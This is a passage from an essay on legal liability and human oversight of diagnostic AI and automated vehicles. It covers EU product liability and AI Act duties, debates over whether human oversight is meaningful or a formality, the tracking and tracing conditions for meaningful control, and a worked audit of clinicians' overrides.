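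Software that shows the basis for its recommendations could also increase a clinician's exposure to liability. If a clinician could check that basis, as the US exemption for decision-support tools requires, a patient's lawyer can argue that the clinician should have done so.

### When the developer answers

If software reaches a diagnosis with no clinician involved, a court has no final human decision to examine. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry suitable insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous retinal screening software, has taken out malpractice insurance. The clinic can still be at fault if it uses the software on a patient it was not intended for or fails to pass on a referral.

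Developers of assistive software are harder to reach, because they can argue that the clinician should have caught the error. A new EU directive on product liability makes this defence less useful. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the old rules. It has several consequences for software:

- Software counts as a product, including AI and software that runs remotely.
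- The manufacturer is liable for a defect without the victim having to prove negligence.
- A manufacturer that controls updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces.
- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if they refuse.
- If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove fully, a court can presume a defect or its causal role when the victim shows that it is likely.

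Someone else's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective program and a careless radiologist together cause harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital. The same applies to a defective car and a careless driver. If the Florida crash had fallen under these rules, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, although the directive does not provide for punitive damages. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

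However, an error does not necessarily make a product defective. In law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Regulators authorised the retinal software knowing that it would miss some people with disease, so a patient whose disease is among the expected misses may find it hard to show that the product was defective. If no clinician was negligent either, it may be that no one has to pay. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

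### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with preventing harm and leaves most questions of compensation to other laws. It classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, and hospitals must assign the oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. This comes close to requiring that whoever oversees a system has both the ability and the authority to do so. A hospital would not meet that requirement if it put a junior doctor in charge of a system but expected them never to override it.

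Amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in 2026 postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that prioritises emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include most diagnostic devices. These dates replace the August 2026 deadline given by Dennstädt and colleagues, although the original timetable already gave AI in medical devices until August 2027. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26 per cent of the hospital representatives in an EU survey felt ready. Cars have their own approval rules, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly.

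Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not go to the patient, but if a hospital never trained its radiologists to use a program, the patient's lawyers could use that as evidence of negligence.

### A deferred mammogram

Suppose an algorithm marks a suspicious area on a doubtful mammogram and passes the image to a radiologist in an EU hospital. The image waits six weeks in a queue. The radiologist then judges the marked area to be scar tissue and clears the woman, who learns 14 months later that she has invasive cancer.

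The radiologist, or the hospital as employer, would answer for the wrong reading if a competent colleague would have recalled the patient. The algorithm's mark would make the decision not to recall her harder to defend, but it would not be conclusive, because many marks are false alarms. A claim over the six-week wait would more likely be made against the hospital, since its managers decided how many cases the algorithm would pass on and how many radiologists would read them. The patient would also have to show that the delay or the misreading made her outcome worse. A few weeks might make no medical difference, while 14 months might.

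The developer would probably owe nothing, because the software found the cancer and passed it on. If the software had instead tagged the mammogram as normal and the radiologist had agreed, the new directive would let the patient claim in full from the developer for a defect in the software, such as an update that had made it worse at detecting cancer in dense breasts. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the hospital would also have to show that the radiologist had the training and authority to disagree. If the reading schedule left only a few seconds for each image tagged as normal, the radiologist would have had no realistic chance to use that authority.

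## Judging whether people have kept, shifted or lost authority

Writers on automation disagree about what happens to authority when someone, such as a hurried radiologist, has it but gets little chance to use it. Some think it has shifted, so that people now decide on goals, limits and exceptions rather than on individual acts. Others think people have gradually lost it and human oversight has become a formality. There is also a case for deliberately giving up some authority where the machine does better.

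### Authority over goals and limits

When a hospital installs software to read scans, the radiologist on duty loses some decisions, but someone now has to choose which patients' scans the software reads, what score triggers an alert and when to switch the software off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer notices that the software's performance has drifted over many patients and retrains it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. The developer never sees the individual patient but can prevent the same error in thousands of others, so human authority may even have grown.

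Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that control comes from people and machines working together, not from human supervision alone. They call it negative control when a person steps in only to correct a fault, and positive control when a person contributes throughout to what the system does. Like Bainbridge, they worry about people who mostly watch, and they add that organisations respond to these supervisors' failures by automating more, which makes the problem worse.

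In the proposed teams, person and machine exchange tasks as circumstances change. Both need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits, and a way to signal changes such as a loss of confidence. They also need to commit to a course of action, so that a deviation is noticeable, and to develop conventions by working together. The H-mode prototype has some of these features, since the driver can feel the machine's planned actions through the stick and either side can abort a change of mode.

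The evidence for this approach is thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of human-machine teams, most of which used laboratory simulations or computer games. Their examples come from defence. They focus mainly on AI built on large general-purpose models, so their argument applies more readily to a diagnostic chatbot than to software that scores mammograms. Close collaboration can also make it harder to establish afterwards who decided what.

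### Oversight as a formality

The best-known argument that human authority has eroded is Green (2021), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise human discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

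Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. London police who checked the matches suggested by a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

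Green argues that oversight policies worsen the problem because they make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the human investigators. The chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96 per cent of the time.

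Some of these policies are also contradictory. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. A hospital makes the same mistake if it buys software to improve diagnoses and then reassures patients that the software doesn't influence their doctors.

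Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think reassures people much as greenwashing does. The phrase fits remote control of a robot, where information flows to the operator and commands flow back, but a person whose colleague keeps them "in the loop" only receives information. A company can therefore use the phrase to describe someone who is merely informed as though they had control. EU data protection law can encourage this, because some of its rights apply only to decisions made solely by machine, and a company may be able to avoid them by adding a nominal human reviewer. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and observation of people in such jobs but have not yet carried them out, so they do not show how common the practice is.

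Green's evidence comes mainly from courts and the police, and applies only partly to medicine. In the PRAIM study, specialists who were free to reject the safety net's alerts changed their minds about 204 women who turned out to have cancer. Green's remedy, "institutional oversight", would also redistribute authority. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval. Both camps want authority to move upwards. They disagree about whether this has happened, because a manager who sets a threshold and never has to defend it has gained authority without the responsibility that should go with it.

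### Giving up authority for better results

Green's framework also allows near-complete automation, depending on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only where research shows that it helps.

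The case for automation applies well to retinal screening and to the emergency braking that Inagaki defends, but not to a choice between two cancer treatments, because that choice depends on which side effects the patient would rather live with.

A system can also limit a person's authority without removing it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a method in which the machine lists possible answers, and the list contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the list has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could not choose an answer from outside the list. But if the chosen probability is 95 per cent, the right answer may be missing from up to five lists in 100, and a doctor who knew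 it could not give it.

Defenders of this position can argue against both other camps that a human decision-maker who makes results worse harms patients, even if that person's presence is reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about combinations of people and AI supports this argument. Green would reply that accuracy is not the only test, since more accurate facial recognition would make unjust surveillance more effective. An algorithm that does better on average may also do worse for some groups of patients.

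The redistribution camp's more practical answer is that a hospital can let software clear retinal photographs that no one has read and still keep the power to stop using it. Giving up authority over individual cases seems right only if someone keeps the authority to take it back and receives the results that would show when to do so.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that matters here. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology later proposed two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply to AI more widely:

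- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or works with the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have and their own responsibility for them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it rises and falls with it, whatever the humidity. Suppose an algorithm flags mammograms largely because they come from a scanner at a specialist hospital, where more of the women have cancer. It might do well in tests, but it would be tracking the scanner instead of signs of cancer in the breast, which are the reason for recalling a woman. It would fail at a clinic with different equipment.

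Tracing can fail even if everyone is conscientious. A car's engineers may know that low sun blinds its cameras but assume the driver is responsible for coping with it. The driver may accept that responsibility without knowing about the problem. Because no one has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, no one is in a position to prevent a crash.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case that failed both conditions. A ration shop in India relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system denied food without responding to the constitutional commitment to provide it, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

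Neither condition requires a person to act at the critical moment. Automatic braking can meet both if it responds to real danger and someone at the manufacturer understands its false alarms and takes responsibility for them. A system may track the reasons of lawmakers or designers instead of the user's. This makes the theory flexible, but it leaves open whose reasons should prevail when a passenger wants to arrive quickly and a cyclist wants more room. Tsamados and colleagues also complain that the theory sets no thresholds for how much training an operator needs or how predictable a system must be.

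To make the theory more practical, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add four requirements. One is that the operational design domain should cover where a system ought to work as well as where it can. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon, but that use is not acceptable. Another is that people and machines need compatible representations of the situation, including who is in charge. A third is that each important decision must be linked to its effects, so that the person making it knows they are responsible and an investigator can later trace any harm back to the decision.

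The remaining requirement is that ability, authority and responsibility be in proportion. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues stress that final authority is not enough on its own. They give the example of a manager who can reject an algorithm's hiring recommendations but signs them all without assessing the candidates. An organisation can correct such a mismatch by giving the manager more time and training, or by moving the responsibility to whoever designed the job that way, but not by adding a line to the manager's job description.

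### Five questions for an assessor

Sterz and colleagues list what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to use it, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. Someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, lacks the power. A person supervising a fleet of automated cars may have the power but lack self-control, if the job is too dull for any normal person to keep their mind on.

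An assessor can turn these conditions into questions about a particular service.

| Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Named people, their recorded reasons and the date of the last review |
| Who can refuse? | Past refusals that changed what happened |
| With what time and information? | Measured time per case, and what the person could see before deciding |
| At what cost? | Targets, paperwork, delays or criticism that follow a refusal |
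| Who can withdraw the system? | A named person, and a service that could carry on without it |

Liu and Xu insist that if a doctor disputes a diagnosis and changes it, the software must put the change into effect. A penalty for overriding the software is easier to overlook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says people have real authority only if an override does not damage their careers because of a productivity target. If a radiologist is expected to read 50 mammograms an hour and each recall takes five extra minutes, every recall puts the radiologist about four mammograms behind. The target therefore discourages recalls even though no rule forbids them.

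Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks this is worth testing because it might prevent careless overrides. But if accepting the machine's answer takes one click, the requirement also makes agreeing easier than overriding, even when the machine is wrong.

People can gradually lose the power to withdraw a system. A hospital that has let half its radiologists go may be formally free to cancel its software contract but unable to read all its scans without the software. An assessor should therefore ask both who could cancel the contract and how the hospital would manage if it lost the software at short notice.

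Authority shared among several people may go unused. Gaube and colleagues applied their own assessment template to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse because the roles were unclear.

### An audit of 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 cases in which software gave a yes-or-no answer and a clinician had the final say. Experts then establish the truth in every case. The software was wrong in 60 cases, and the clinicians corrected 21 of them. They also reversed 40 of the software's 940 right answers. The number of errors in the final decisions is

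(60 − 21) + 40 = 79

Without the clinicians, it would have been 60.

These clinicians had the right to override the software and did so 61 times. Their decisions took effect, but only 34 per cent of the overrides were correct. The table compares their hospital (A) with three others that use the same software on similar cases. All four hospitals are invented.

| Hospital | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers reversed | Final errors |
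|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 21 | 40 | 79 |
| B | 61 | 50 | 11 | 21 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Hospitals A and B have the same number of overrides, but A makes nearly four times as many errors. Hospital C's clinicians seldom override the software and are always right when they do. Green notes that European and British data protection authorities, in their guidance, treat very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. By that standard, A appears to have more human control than C, and D could appear to have more than it does now if its clinicians overrode the software at random.

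Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer has to distinguish signs of trouble from noise. An audit therefore needs at least two rates. At hospital A, clinicians corrected 35 per cent of the software's errors and reversed 4.3 per cent of its right answers. To calculate both rates, the auditors must also check cases in which the clinician agreed with the software. If they examined only the 61 overrides, they would miss the 39 software errors that clinicians accepted. They should also compare both rates across patient groups, as Green suggests doing with overrides to detect racial disparities.

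A single audit gives only a rough estimate. Because this one included just 60 software errors, the true correction rate at A could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 48 per cent.

The total of 79 is not conclusive either, because some errors do more harm than others. If all 21 corrections were bleeds in the brain that the software had missed, and all 40 wrong reversals were false alarms, the clinicians would have done more good than harm provided that missing a bleed is more than 40 ÷ 21, or about 1.9, times as harmful as a false alarm, which it almost certainly is. If the corrections were false alarms and the reversals were missed bleeds, the clinicians would have done far more harm than the 19 extra errors suggest.

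The figures also don't show why hospital A's clinicians did badly. They may lack the skill to judge the software, or they may have had only 30 seconds for each case. The auditors could test this by giving all the clinicians archived cases with known errors and allowing a random half of the clinicians twice the usual time. If the group with more time corrects many more errors than the other group, the schedule has been preventing clinicians from using their authority. If it does no better, the hospital should consider more training, better information or a smaller role for the clinician.

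### A supervised car and a head scan

The five questions give quite different results for two hypothetical arrangements from the literature. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver need not hold the wheel but must supervise the car constantly, so this is assisted driving, although the researchers call it conditionally automated. The car does not monitor the driver. If it needs help, it displays a message and sounds a loud alert. Gaube and colleagues describe software that looks for acute bleeding in head scans, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability.

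Where the descriptions leave gaps, the answers below are the most natural reading.

| Question | Supervised car | Head-scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The manufacturer | A hospital committee limits which patients the software is used for |
| Who can refuse? | The driver, at any time | The radiologist, who can change the report |
| With what time and information? | Perhaps seconds, after a long period with nothing to do | Minutes, with the image, the marked areas and a probability |
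| At what cost? | A hurried takeover that may itself cause a crash | Extra reading time, and blame if the radiologist is wrong |
| Who can withdraw the system? | The driver for one car, the manufacturer or a regulator for all of them | The clinical lead, who can suspend it for the affected conditions |

The driver has full formal authority over the car and is responsible for supervising it, but may have lost track of the traffic by the time the alert sounds. The driver is then responsible for more than they can handle, and the manufacturer adds to the problem by emphasising the car's autonomy in its marketing. The driver's authority has eroded, even though they can take the wheel whenever they like.

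Authority over the head-scan software seems to have been redistributed. The radiologist decides each case, a senior radiologist audits decisions, safety officers watch for drift, and the clinical lead can suspend the software and report the problem to the vendor. But this is a plan, so an assessor would still want to know how long radiologists actually spend on each scan and whether the lead has ever suspended the software.

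### Patients, passengers and other road users

Even in the better arrangement, staff hold all the authority. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 20 people in Britain on medical AI, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. All had concerns, including loss of autonomy, unexplained decisions, and exclusion because of disability, language or cost. They thought responsibility for dealing with such harms was shared among several parties but lay mainly with regulators. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it shows a range of concerns but not how common they are.

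The researchers gave the example of DAISY, a triage system for emergency departments that some of them had helped develop. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, and connected devices measure signs such as blood pressure. The system suggests possible conditions and further tests, which a practitioner approves, amends or rejects. Patients have less control than the practitioner, although the system is used only with their consent. A patient who struggles with the tablet may give a misleading history, and the practitioner may not realise that anything is missing.

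A patient's right to refuse also has to be usable. If a woman can insist on two human readers but would then wait four months longer for her result, she has little real choice. To decide, she would need to know that an algorithm was involved, what the alternative was and how long it would take. She has no say in the threshold unless the screening programme consults patients before setting it.

Passengers in a driverless taxi have less say than its remote staff. In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) proposes giving them more. Before a trip, the car might ask passengers whether it should protect its occupants first or minimise harm overall, and explain in everyday language how their risk compares with that of pedestrians. Parks argues that a passenger who never agreed to be sacrificed for others would be wronged even if the car saved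 more lives.

Under the proposal, a passenger who chose to put the occupants first would be making a decision about the safety of pedestrians who had no chance to object. Liu and Xu argue more convincingly that society should settle such priorities and not leave them to programmers, and their argument applies equally to passengers.

Pedestrians and cyclists have the weakest position. They never agreed to take part, and they can refuse only by staying off the street. Parks points out that much of the risk from automated vehicles falls on them and on couriers, often in places where the roads already serve them badly. Parks proposes asking whether those affected can signal distress to the system and hold someone recognisable to account. A cyclist whom a driverless taxi keeps passing too closely would need a phone number on the car, a person who answers it, and an authority able to change how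 the cars drive or take them off the road.

Green's public review would give such people a say before a system is introduced. Green designed it for government agencies, but a city or national regulator could require something similar before allowing a fleet onto its streets, as could a public health service before letting software clear scans alone. Reviews take time, and more people die during a delay if the system is safer than what it replaces. But a review would let a cyclist influence the thresholds before the car is on the road, which an override button inside the car cannot do.
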